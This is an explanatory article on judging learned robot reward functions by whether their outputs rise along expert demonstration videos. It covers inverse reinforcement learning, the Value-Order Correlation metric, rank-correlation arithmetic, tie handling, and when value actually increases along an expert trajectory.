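# Evaluating learned reward functions by whether reward rises along expert trajectories

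## Why check a learned reward against an expert's trajectory?

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or to each step from one situation to the next. This rule is easy to write for chess but hard to write for tidying a kitchen, so researchers often learn a reward function from data, such as recordings of people doing the task, people's judgements of which of two attempts was better, or video. Before a robot acts on a learned reward function, researchers want to know whether it rewards the right things. One quick check is to run the function on a recording of an expert doing the task and see whether the reward rises as the task nears completion.

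### Reward, return and value

For a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf, the *state* is everything in the scene that affects what happens next, such as the joint angles, the grip on the cup and the position of the shelf. An *action* is a command to the motors. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each of several actions. A *Markov decision process*, the standard model in the field, consists of the states, the actions, a reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. A *trajectory* is one run through this process, and an *expert trajectory* is a recorded run by a competent demonstrator, such as a person steering the arm by remote control. Real robots usually have camera images rather than the full state, and learned reward functions in robotics commonly take video frames as input.

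Suppose that the reward is 1 at the step on which the robot sets the cup down on the shelf, and 0 at every other step. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. If the expert needs five steps (reach, grasp, lift, carry, release) and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the rewards along the run are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, while the values are about 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1. The values rise at every step even though the reward stays at zero until the last one. This matters because many of the functions that roboticists check for a rising output are estimates of value, even when they are later used as rewards.

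### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took up the opposite problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Control theorists had encountered this problem earlier, and *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits a first formulation to Kalman in 1964. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, explain that a robot often has to work in a different setting from the expert's, for instance in the real world after demonstrations in a simulator, and that copying the expert's actions can fail there. With the expert's reward function, the robot could plan afresh for the new setting.

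In the simplest version of the problem, a reward function $r$ explains the expert's policy $\pi_E$ if no other policy has a higher value under $r$ from the starting state $s_0$:

$$\pi_E \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s_0; r)$$

Too many functions meet this condition. The simplest is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so all policies, including the expert's, tie for best. Any other constant reward has the same effect if the length of the run does not depend on the policy. Shifting and rescaling a reward function also make no difference. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of four states with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, which become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3.

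Less trivial rewards can also explain the expert's behaviour. The recording of the robot arm fits a reward for putting the cup on the shelf, but it also fits a reward for emptying the table. Nothing in the room where the expert worked distinguishes the two. With a rubbish bin beside the table, however, dropping the cup in the bin would satisfy only the second reward. Lazzati and Metelli call the set of all rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour the *feasible set*, and stress that rewards in this set can lead to different policies in a new environment.

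Recording the same expert for longer does not settle which reward the expert is pursuing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who credit the observation to Russell (1998), note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentified. Their solution requires demonstrations of the expert pursuing the same reward under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment. Without such data, researchers have to add assumptions. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), they have commonly imposed constraints until the data single out one reward function. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. The popular maximum-entropy method, which Shah, Lisowska and colleagues use in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*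 (2026), assumes that the expert produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

Recent work still faces this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a constant reward also satisfies all the constraints of its method, and that the solver may return one. To avoid this, the method penalizes rewards that make actions look optimal when no demonstrator took them. It also prefers the reward with the largest gap in return between the demonstrators and a policy known or assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random.

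All these assumptions are reasonable, but none of them comes from the recordings. A good fit to the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is the right one, since the all-zero function also fits them perfectly. The learned reward needs a further test.

### Two direct tests and their price

The obvious test is to compare the learned reward with the *ground-truth reward*, the one that defines the task. This is sometimes possible in a simulator. In *VIP*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained an image network on first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. The network turns each image into a list of numbers. The closer a frame's list is to the goal image's list, the higher the frame's value, and the reward for a step is the increase in value. In a simulated kitchen, they plotted these rewards against a hand-made reward that combines the position errors of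 the object and the robot with bonuses for getting close. On 8 of 12 tasks, the two were highly correlated from at least one camera angle, with an $R^2$ as high as 0.95.

That result is informative, but it depended on a simulator that supplies the exact position of every object and on a carefully tuned, hand-made reward. Neither exists for a real kitchen table, and if both did, there would be little reason to learn a reward.

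The alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how well the policy does the task. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, describe this as the standard way to evaluate a reward, but object that it takes a lot of computation and doesn't separate the quality of the reward from the effectiveness of the training.

The experiments with VIP show how serious the second fault can be. Ma and colleagues gave their learned reward to a planner that tries a batch of candidate action sequences at each step and favours those with the highest reward. With 32 candidates per step, the robot solved roughly 30% of the tasks. Larger batches raised this to 44% with the same reward function. Several rival image networks, however, often did worse as the search became stronger. Ma and colleagues attribute this to many local peaks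 in the reward that are unrelated to progress on the task.

Another experiment in the same work is even stronger evidence against judging rewards by the policies trained on them, because doing so would have given a correct reward a score of zero. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning on the simulator's own success signal, which is about as close to a ground-truth reward as one can get, and it solved none of the tasks. A signal that rewards only completion gives the agent nothing to learn from until it happens to complete the task, and in these tasks that happened too rarely.

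Testing a reward function by training policies takes more work when the function is meant to cover more tasks and robots. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) wanted a single function for a large range of both. They asked an off-the-shelf vision-language model, which takes both images and text, what percentage of the task was complete in each frame of a video. Testing such a function through policies would require separate training for every task and every kind of robot, including robots the experimenter has no access to. They trained policies for seven tasks on a real two-armed robot, with ten trials per task, while their tests on recordings covered 51 datasets, 20 kinds of robot and more than 300 tasks.

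### Reading the curve by eye

The larger test was feasible because it needs only the recordings. The learned function's output is computed for each frame of a video of an expert doing the task, to see how it changes over time. This can be done without running a robot or writing down the true reward. In *LIV*, which extends VIP to goals expressed in words, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) reason that on a video showing direct progress towards a goal, the distance between the current frame and the goal should steadily fall, so the value should steadily rise. They plotted these distances for videos of people and robots from outside the training data before they trained any policy.

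The reasoning depends on the *monotonicity assumption*, which is that the quantity being estimated increases at every step of an expert trajectory. In the cup example, the five values from 0.66 to 1 satisfy this assumption, but the five rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 do not. Ma, Hejna and colleagues make the assumption true by defining value as *progress*, which goes from 0 at the start to 1 when the goal is reached and, on an expert trajectory, equals elapsed time divided by total time.

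Even in this simple form, the check can catch some bad rewards. The all-zero reward passes every test of consistency with the demonstrations, but it fails this check because it stays flat along the expert's trajectory.

For some years researchers judged the curves by looking at them. In *VIP*, Ma and colleagues overlaid the distance curves of several image networks for a few "representative videos", rescaling each curve to start at 1, and observed that their own was the smoothest. The others had what they called bumps, steps at which the distance to the goal rises even though the demonstrator is making progress. Ma, Hejna and colleagues later named this practice the "eye-test" and objected that it covers only a few selected videos. Impressions of smoothness are also hard to compare between papers, and the person judging has usually built one of the methods being compared.

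An appendix to the VIP paper takes a first step from judging by eye to measuring. It reports the proportion of steps that are bumps, averaged over whole datasets. On the paper's own robot demonstrations, each 50 frames long, the proportion was 0.243 for VIP and 0.323 for R3M, an earlier network trained on the same human videos. For CLIP, a general-purpose network for matching images with captions, it was 0.438, close to the one half that pure noise would produce. This ranking matches the one made by eye. But even VIP moved in the wrong direction on about twelve of the 49 steps in an average expert demonstration, so "smooth" is a somewhat misleading description.

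Counting bumps also has a weakness, because it compares only neighbouring frames. Suppose one function outputs 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9 for a ten-frame video. It falls on five of the nine steps, though the general trend is right. Another function outputs 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. It falls only once, but that fall puts the sixth frame below the second. The second function scores better on bump count, but the first scores better on *rank correlation*, which measures how well two orderings agree over the whole sequence. Spearman's rho, a common version, is 0.94 for the first function and 0.64 for the second.

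Ma, Hejna and colleagues replaced judging by eye with Value-Order Correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted values and the chronological order of a video's frames. It runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. A computer can calculate it for thousands of videos, so no one has to choose which ones to look at.

### What an ordinal score leaves out

VOC is an *ordinal* score, meaning it depends only on the order of the predicted numbers. For a video of five frames, the outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and the outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 1000 both get a perfect score of 1.

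Checking only how a model orders the frames makes it possible to compare models whose values have no common unit. VIP's values are negative distances, LIV's measure the angle between two vectors, and the vision-language model's are percentages, but all of them can be used to put frames in order. Some of the information this discards doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every value, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the direction or relative size of any step.

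The relative sizes themselves are another matter. The VIP researchers thought them important enough to supplement their bump count with a histogram of the reward at each step, on the grounds that a good function should show many small gains and few violent swings. And when Ma, Hejna and colleagues used predicted values to train a policy, they gave each recorded action a weight of

$$\exp\big(\tau\,(v_{k+1} - v_k)\big)$$

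where $v_k$ is the predicted value at step $k$ and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly the differences count. The weight depends entirely on the size of the step from one value to the next. With the outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 1000, the last action would swamp all the others in training, and the rank score would still be 1.

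## How is the rank score computed?

Researchers use Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau or pairwise accuracy to measure how closely a model's predictions follow the order of a video's frames. The three can give quite different numbers for the same predictions.

### Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

Suppose a model outputs 10, 30, 20, 50, 90 and 70 for six frames of an expert video. To calculate Spearman's rho, replace each prediction with its rank, counting up from the lowest. This gives 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, where a perfect model would have 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. If $d_i$ is the difference between the rank of frame $i$ and its position in the video, and no two predictions are equal, then for $n$ frames

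$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The differences here are 0, 1, −1, 0, 1 and −1. Their squares add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. The formula is a shortcut for the ordinary correlation between the ranks and the positions, and it is exact only when there are no ties.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of frames instead. A pair is *concordant* if the later frame has the higher prediction and *discordant* if it has the lower one. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs in all,

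$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

Six frames make 15 pairs. Two pairs are discordant: the second and third frames (30, then 20) and the fifth and sixth (90, then 70). The other 13 are concordant, so tau is (13 − 2)/15, or about 0.73.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, $A = C/N$, which is 13/15 or about 0.87. Without ties, every pair that isn't concordant is discordant, so $D = N - C$ and

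$$\tau = \frac{C - (N - C)}{N} = 2A - 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Without ties, accuracy and tau carry the same information on different scales, so an accuracy of 0.87 is equivalent to a tau of about 0.73. Random predictions get about half the pairs right, which gives an accuracy of 0.5 and a tau of 0. Their rho is also 0 on average. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) states that the standard rank correlations are guaranteed to average exactly zero over all possible pairs of rankings.

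A single frame that is far out of place can lower rho more than tau. Suppose the predictions are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0, where only the last frame is wrong. The ranks are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1. Five frames are one place off and the last is five places off, so the squared differences add up to 30 and rho is only about 0.14. The last frame is on the wrong side of all five of its pairs, but the other ten pairs are in order, so tau is about 0.33. Rho is lower than tau here, unlike in the first example, because squaring gives a single large displacement more weight.

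### What one error costs in a long video

The same mistake lowers the score much less in a longer video. If the predictions for $n$ frames rise until the last frame, which gets the lowest value, rho is $1 - 6/(n+1)$ and tau is $1 - 4/n$.

| Frames | Rho | Tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

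A reward function can score 0.98 on a 300-frame video even if it gives the last frame the lowest value. This can be a serious error, because the last frame shows the finished task, with the cup standing on the shelf. A robot trained to maximize this reward could learn to hold the cup just above the shelf and never let go.

Errors in the middle of a video lower the score even less. If a model reverses the order of five consecutive frames out of 30 and gets everything else right, rho is 0.99 and tau is 0.95. If it reverses ten consecutive frames, rho is still 0.93, but tau falls to 0.79.

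One possible remedy is a weighted rank correlation, which can count errors at some positions, such as the end of the video, more heavily than others. But as *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* points out, the average of these coefficients for unrelated rankings may differ from zero, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the model did better than chance.

### Kendall's tau in video alignment

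Video alignment researchers were scoring frame order with Kendall's tau some years before VOC. Aligning two videos of the same action, such as two people pouring a drink, means matching the frames that show the same moment in the action. Bar-Shalom, Leifman and colleagues (2023) describe the measure in *Weakly-Supervised Representation Learning for Video Alignment and Analysis* and credit it to a 2019 paper by Dwibedi and colleagues.

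A network first turns every frame into a list of numbers. For each pair of frames in one video, a program then finds the frame most similar to each in the other video. The pair is concordant if the two matches come in the same order as the original frames. The program calculates tau over all pairs of frames, and the researchers average it over all pairs of test videos. Like VOC, this method needs no human labels, because the recordings supply the correct order. The main difference is that VOC has one number per frame and compares the order of those numbers with the time order of the frames in the same video. Ma and colleagues present VOC as a formal version of the eye-test, not as an extension of the alignment work.

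Results in video alignment show how little the score can distinguish near its maximum. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained three versions of their network on videos of pouring, one with each of two training objectives and a third with both. Their taus were 0.990, 0.995 and 0.995. The researchers also measured how often the aligned frames of two videos came from the same labeled phase of pouring, and the three versions scored 81%, 85% and 90%. The second version's tau was very slightly higher than the third's, even though the third was five points better at matching phases. This fits the arithmetic above, since once the overall order is right, the remaining errors are mostly local and barely affect tau.

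### From a video to a VOC score

In the procedure of Ma and colleagues, most of the work lies in getting predictions out of a general-purpose vision-language model. It goes as follows:

1. Take an expert video and a written description of the task. If the dataset has no descriptions, use the last frame of the video as a picture of the goal.
2. Select 30 frames, however long the video is. This makes results comparable across datasets with different lengths and frame rates.
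3. Shuffle the frames. When the researchers left them in chronological order, the model tended to output steadily rising numbers whatever the video showed.
4. Show the model the first frame separately, labelled as the initial scene with 0% of the task complete. This frame serves as an anchor. A video of a door opening looks, when reversed, like a video of a door closing, so without an anchor the model might have no way to tell which end came first.
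5. Ask the model to describe each shuffled frame and then give a whole number from 0 to 100 for the percentage complete. The model produces all its answers in one response, so each can take account of the earlier ones.
6. Put the numbers back in chronological order and calculate their rank correlation with the order of the frames.

Only the last step computes VOC, but the earlier steps strongly affect the result. For instance, when the researchers asked about each frame in a separate request, the average VOC on one robot dataset fell from 0.74 to −0.08.

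The anchor can also raise the score that guessing would produce. In the published equations, the first frame appears both on its own and among the shuffled frames. If the calculation includes it, a model that recognizes this frame and guesses the other 29 gets an average rho of about 0.10 instead of 0. That is small compared with 0.74, but close to the median VOC of 0.12 on the researchers' hardest set of tasks without worked examples in the prompt.

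Other researchers use the name VOC but obtain the predictions differently. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that rate robot behaviour, keeps the frames in order. For several general-purpose models, it scores each chosen moment with a separate request that includes the frames up to that moment. A VOC from this benchmark therefore measures performance on a different task from a VOC based on shuffled frames, even for the same model and video.

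### Ties and the published formula

Ma and colleagues define VOC, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$\text{VOC} = \text{rank-correlation}\big(\text{argsort}(v_1, \dots, v_T),\ (1, \dots, T)\big)$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_T$ are the predicted values. They don't specify which rank correlation they mean. Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGVL*, a public benchmark based on the same procedure, repeat the formula and allow "Spearman or Kendall". OpenGVL's *Task Completion Leaderboard* settles on Spearman. For the six-frame example at the start of this section, the choice is between 0.89 and 0.73.

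The function argsort returns the positions of the values in sorted order, not their ranks. For the values 30, 10, 20, 40, the ranks are 3, 1, 2, 4, but argsort gives 2, 3, 1, 4, because the lowest value is in position 2, the next lowest in position 3, and so on. Against the correct order 1, 2, 3, 4, both lists have a rho of 0.4 and a tau of 0.33. They match because, without ties, each list is the inverse of the other, so both have the same displacements and the same number of reversed pairs.

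When predictions are tied, argsort still has to put them in some order, and the predictions don't determine which. Suppose a model outputs 50 for every frame. If the values are in chronological order and the sorting routine leaves ties where they were, argsort returns 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model gets a perfect score of 1 even though its predictions don't distinguish any frames. A different sorting routine could give a different score, and argsort in the Python library NumPy doesn't guarantee by default that equal values keep their order.

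Spearman's rho usually gives tied frames the average of the ranks they occupy. A constant prediction therefore gives every frame the same rank, and the correlation becomes zero divided by zero. PyTorch's Ignite library uses a function from SciPy, another Python library, that returns "not a number" for a constant list. A single such result makes an average over many videos "not a number" too. Murali Group's *Source code for BLEval.Spearman*, which compares rankings of links between genes, leaves constant lists out.

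Liu and colleagues define VOC as Spearman's rho and set it to 0 for constant predictions. This is sensible because constant predictions contain no more information about order than random ones. They confirmed it with two artificial models. One always output 0.5 and scored exactly 0, and the other output random numbers between 0 and 1 and averaged 0.002. The definitions in the OpenGVL paper and on its leaderboard don't include this rule, so anyone who programs the formula as printed may give a constant model a score of 1, while anyone who applies SciPy's Spearman function directly to the values will get no score.

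Fully constant predictions may be rare, but partial ties are not. One family of models in RoboValue, called RoboReward, rates progress on a scale with only five levels. Suppose such a model rates a 30-frame video as well as the scale allows, with the first six frames at the lowest level, the next six at the second level, and so on. Its score depends on how the program handles ties:

| Rule for ties | Five levels, six frames each | Same value for all 30 frames |
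|---|---|---|
| Argsort, equal values keep their order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spearman's rho with average ranks | 0.98 | undefined (0 in RoboValue) |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.91 | undefined |
| Kendall's tau, tied pairs count as neither | 0.83 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau, tied pairs count as discordant | 0.66 | −1 |

Tau-b is a version of Kendall's tau that divides by a smaller number when there are ties. The last row uses Bar-Shalom and colleagues' rule for video alignment, which counts any pair that isn't concordant as discordant. Under this rule, a model that gives every frame the same reward gets the same score as one that ranks the frames in reverse order.

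Ties also mean that pairwise accuracy no longer equals (tau + 1)/2. In the five-level example, 360 of the 435 pairs are in the right order, an accuracy of 0.83. If tied pairs count as neither concordant nor discordant, tau is also 0.83, so (tau + 1)/2 is 0.91. The two are equal only if accuracy counts each tied pair as half right.

### How many frames?

With few frames, a score can be high by chance. For random predictions on $n$ frames, the standard deviation of Spearman's rho is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.45 for six frames, 0.27 for 15 and 0.19 for 30. A rho of 0.3 on one 15-frame video is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are better than random.

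Averaging over videos reduces this noise. Budzianowski and colleagues averaged over 50 videos from each dataset, using 15 random frames per video because some of their models could not take in more. For a model that guesses, such an average has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The smallest of the three models they tested from Google's Gemma 3 family scored about the same as guessing. Its eight averages, for four datasets with and without worked examples in the prompt, were all within about 0.05 of zero.

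Beyond a certain point, extra frames may have little effect on the score. Liu and colleagues halved and doubled the number of frames for Cycle-VOC, a variant that plays each video forward and then backward. None of the four models' scores changed by more than half a point out of 100, and the models stayed in the same order. Cycle-VOC is an average of two Spearman correlations, so ordinary VOC is probably about as stable in this benchmark.

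This may not hold for the method with shuffled frames, which puts all the frames into one prompt. Going from 30 frames to 15 then changes the model's input as well as the number of values in the correlation. Budzianowski and colleagues list other ways of choosing frames as a question for future work.

Some scores for GPT-4o suggest that such details of the set-up matter a great deal. On a dataset from Berkeley, Ma and colleagues report an average VOC of 0.83, while Budzianowski and colleagues report 0.41. On a New York University dataset of a Franka robot arm, Ma and colleagues report 0.17 and Budzianowski and colleagues report 0.53. The two groups used different numbers of frames and videos, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between, so we can't tell from these figures which change was responsible. The Berkeley dataset scores higher in one paper and the New York University dataset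 in the other, which is a good reason not to compare VOC scores from different papers as though they were on one scale.

### Averages and missing answers

Ma and colleagues calculated VOC for each video and averaged it over 20 videos per dataset. Liu and colleagues averaged over the simulated tasks and the real-world tasks separately, then averaged the two results. Because there are 15 simulated tasks and 20 real ones, each simulated task counts slightly more than each real one when a model is tested on all of them.

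How researchers handle unusable answers matters more. Vision-language models sometimes refuse to rate a video or answer in the wrong format. In the histograms of Ma and colleagues, these cases appear as a tall bar at −1, the score for a perfectly reversed order. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on each of 18 videos and refuses to rate two others. Its average is 0.62 if refusals count as −1, 0.72 if they count as 0, and 0.80 if the researchers leave them out.

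Some of the published averages are hard to explain without refusals. One dataset averages exactly −1 with both Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but it is unlikely that both models put the frames of every sampled video in exactly reverse order. RoboNet, a collection of largely exploratory robot movements, averages −0.85 with Gemini and 0.24 with GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues attribute the low score to movements with no smooth order to recover, but aimless movement should produce scores near 0. Seventeen unusable answers and three scores of 0, however, would average −0.85. A strongly negative average may therefore reflect refusals more than the order in which the model puts the frames.

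### Repeated frames

Even a perfect model can score below 1 if some frames look the same. Suppose the robot arm stands still for ten of the 30 frames. After shuffling, the images don't show the order of those ten. If a model gets everything else right, it gets a rho of 0.98 with average ranks when it gives the ten frames the same value, and averages about 0.96 when it puts them in random order. Under the alignment researchers' rule that ties are discordant, the model with equal values gets a tau of only 0.79.

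Repeated movements lower rho far more. Suppose a robot wipes a table with six identical strokes, each lasting five frames, and the images show where the cloth is but not how clean the table is. A model that rates each frame by how far the cloth has moved along the stroke will output the same five values six times, so its rho is 0.16 even if it locates the cloth perfectly.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues point out this limit in video alignment, where Kendall's tau assumes that a video has no repeated frames. Ma and colleagues likewise consider VOC most suitable for tasks without a repeating cycle, where an expert's frames have only one correct order. They list wiping and stirring as tasks that may cause trouble.

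## When does reward really rise along an expert's trajectory?

VOC is a fair test only when the monotonicity assumption holds. Reward, value and progress differ in whether they satisfy it, although roboticists often use the three words for the same curve.

### Four quantities

At step $t$ of an expert trajectory with $T$ steps, a model could be estimating any of these:

- the *reward* $r_t$ at that step
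- the *accumulated reward* so far, $r_1 + \dots + r_t$
- the *value* $V_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots$, which covers the rest of the run
- *progress*, $t/T$, which doesn't depend on the rewards at all

Suppose an expert earns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the run then ends. Without discounting, the four quantities are:

| Step | Reward | Accumulated reward | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
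| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1.00 |

The reward rises and the value falls at every step, so a model that reproduced the reward exactly would have a VOC of 1, and one that reproduced the value exactly would have a VOC of −1.

Recent papers mix these quantities, though *Beyond Pixels*, discussed below, keeps them apart. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains a "value model" to output current task progress. *Motus2* (2026), which describes a model for robot hands, uses $r_t$, the usual symbol for reward, for the training target in its section on "progress-based value learning". That target is the length of a video segment divided by the time remaining when the segment starts. For a video split into five one-step segments, this gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1, which matches none of the four quantities above. Zhang, Wu and colleagues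 (2026), in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, complain that methods described in similar terms often solve different problems.

### Three versions of the assumption

The monotonicity assumption also differs from paper to paper. Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, apply it to the reward itself, and only as a tendency. They assume that a state seen later in a demonstration should "typically" earn more than one seen earlier. Their model takes two images with rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$ and gives the probability that image $b$ came later as

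$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_b - r_a))}$$

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if $b$'s reward is higher by 1, and is still 0.27 if $b$'s reward is lower by 1. The model can therefore fit a demonstration in which the reward sometimes stays level or drops.

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) allow no such exceptions in *Rank2Reward*. They assume that the demonstrations are optimal and that optimal trajectories make monotonic progress. Formally, their Assumption 1 is that the true reward is always greater than some positive number $\epsilon$. They write that this "suggests" that the value under an optimal policy increases monotonically.

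Ma and colleagues define value as $t/T$, so it rises along every recording by definition. This leaves open whether elapsed time is what we want the model to estimate.

### The condition for a rising value

Whether the value rises in a given task is a matter of simple algebra. If the task is deterministic, meaning that each action has only one possible outcome, the value at one step equals the reward there plus the discounted value at the next:

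$$V_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1}$$

Solving for $V_{t+1}$ and subtracting $V_t$ gives

$$V_{t+1} - V_t = \frac{(1-\gamma)V_t - r_t}{\gamma}$$

The value therefore rises exactly when

$$r_t < (1-\gamma)V_t$$

A constant reward $c$ received forever is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the right-hand side, $(1-\gamma)V_t$, is the constant reward that would be worth as much as everything the expert is about to receive. The value rises when the current reward is below that level. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the right-hand side is 0, so the value rises only when the current reward is negative.

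Control engineers know this condition with the signs reversed, because they minimize costs. To prove that a controller will reach its target, they use a Lyapunov function, which falls at every step on the way there. The expected future cost falls exactly when the current cost is *more* than $(1-\gamma)$ times that future cost. Without discounting, any positive cost is enough. This fits the established result, cited by Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, that the value function of a suitable control problem with positive costs is a Lyapunov function.

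Discounting removes this guarantee, even if the controller is optimal. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) gives the example of a number $x$ that doubles at every step unless the controller adds a correction $u$. The cost per step is $x^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller brings $x$ to zero only if the discount factor is above 1/3. With a discount factor of 1/4, the optimal controller lets $x$ grow by about 22% per step, because postponing the correction gives a lower total discounted cost than making it now. The discounted future cost therefore rises at every step, even though the controller is an optimal expert for its task.

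### A corridor with three rewards

Suppose an expert walks along a corridor of four squares, with the goal in the last one. Here are three possible reward functions for the same walk:

| Reward function | γ | Reward in each square | Accumulated reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| Cost of 1 per step | 1 | −1, −1, −1, 0 | −1, −2, −3, −3 | −3, −2, −1, 0 |
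| 1 in every square | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The value rises with a goal reward because a reward of 0 is less than a tenth of any positive value. It rises with a cost per step because −1 is less than 0. With a reward of 1 in every square, it falls, because there is less and less left to collect. (In this last case the walk is optimal only if every run lasts four steps whatever the expert does. If the run ended on reaching the goal, the expert would do better to linger.)

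With a goal reward or a penalty per step, the reward stays level until the last square, so a model that returned the ground-truth reward exactly would score much lower on VOC than one that returned the value. On a 30-frame video, for example, a reward that is 0 until the last frame and then 1 has a Spearman's rho of only 0.31, using average ranks for ties.

### From positive reward to rising value

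Yang and colleagues infer from a positive reward that the value rises, but the corridor with a reward of 1 in every square is a counterexample. Positive rewards guarantee only that the *accumulated* reward rises. For the value to rise too, each reward must be less than $(1-\gamma)V_t$. Discounting makes this possible for positive rewards but doesn't ensure it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values in the corridor still fall, from 3.44 to 2.71, 1.9 and 1.

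Some goal-reaching tasks do meet both conditions. Suppose the expert earns a small reward $c$ at each step on the way and a single larger reward $R$ at the goal, where the run ends. The condition then becomes

$$0 < c < (1-\gamma)R$$

With a goal reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, $c$ has to be below 0.1 for the values to rise. In the corridor, a $c$ of 0.05 gives rising values of 0.86, 0.91, 0.95 and 1, while a $c$ of 0.2 gives falling values of 1.27, 1.19, 1.1 and 1. If the discount factor is 0.99, the limit on $c$ drops to 0.01.

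The condition is much easier to meet if the expert stays at the goal and keeps earning $R$ forever. The value then rises on the way to the goal whenever $c < R$. For example, with $c = 0.1$, $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the values at successive steps are 7.56, 8.29, 9.1 and 10.

Yang and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that positive rewards are common in goal-reaching tasks and that most problems have some valid reward function of this kind. If a run goes on forever with discounting, adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all positive. This raises every value by the same amount, so the order of the values doesn't change. But then the value rises because the goal gives more reward than the other states, not because the rewards are positive. Two of the most familiar rewards for reaching a goal, a single reward on arrival and a penalty for each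 step, violate Assumption 1 and still make the value rise.

If the run has a fixed length and no discounting, adding a constant to the reward can turn a rising value curve into a falling one. Suppose we add 2 to the reward in each square of the corridor, where each step before the goal had a reward of −1. The rewards are now 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the values are 5, 4, 3 and 2 instead of −3, −2, −1 and 0. Every policy's return goes up by 8, so the same policies are optimal. Whether the value rises can therefore depend on the zero point of the reward scale, which we can't infer from the expert's behaviour.

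The gap in the argument weakens the justification for Rank2Reward more than the method itself. Yang and colleagues train a network on pairs of frames from the same demonstration to score the later frame higher. This requires steady progress in the videos, but not a positive reward. They then convert the score into a probability $p$ that the frame is further along than the start, and use $\log p$ as one part of the reward for training a robot. Since $p$ is below 1, $\log p$ is negative in every state, even though Assumption 1 makes the true reward positive everywhere. Yang and colleagues call $p$ "value function-like", so the negative sign isn't a contradiction, but it shows how much the learned quantity differs from the reward in the assumption.

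### Elapsed time as a value

Ma and colleagues write that estimating progress is equivalent to learning a value "under specific choices of reward function". Their value has no discounting, so the reward that turns $t/T$ into a value is easy to find. Before the last step it must be

$$r_t = V_t - V_{t+1} = \frac{t}{T} - \frac{t+1}{T} = -\frac{1}{T}$$

and at the last step it must be 1. For a five-step run, the rewards are −0.2 four times and then 1, and the values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The expert pays a small cost for each step, and the bonus at the end supplies the offset that makes the final value 1 instead of 0.

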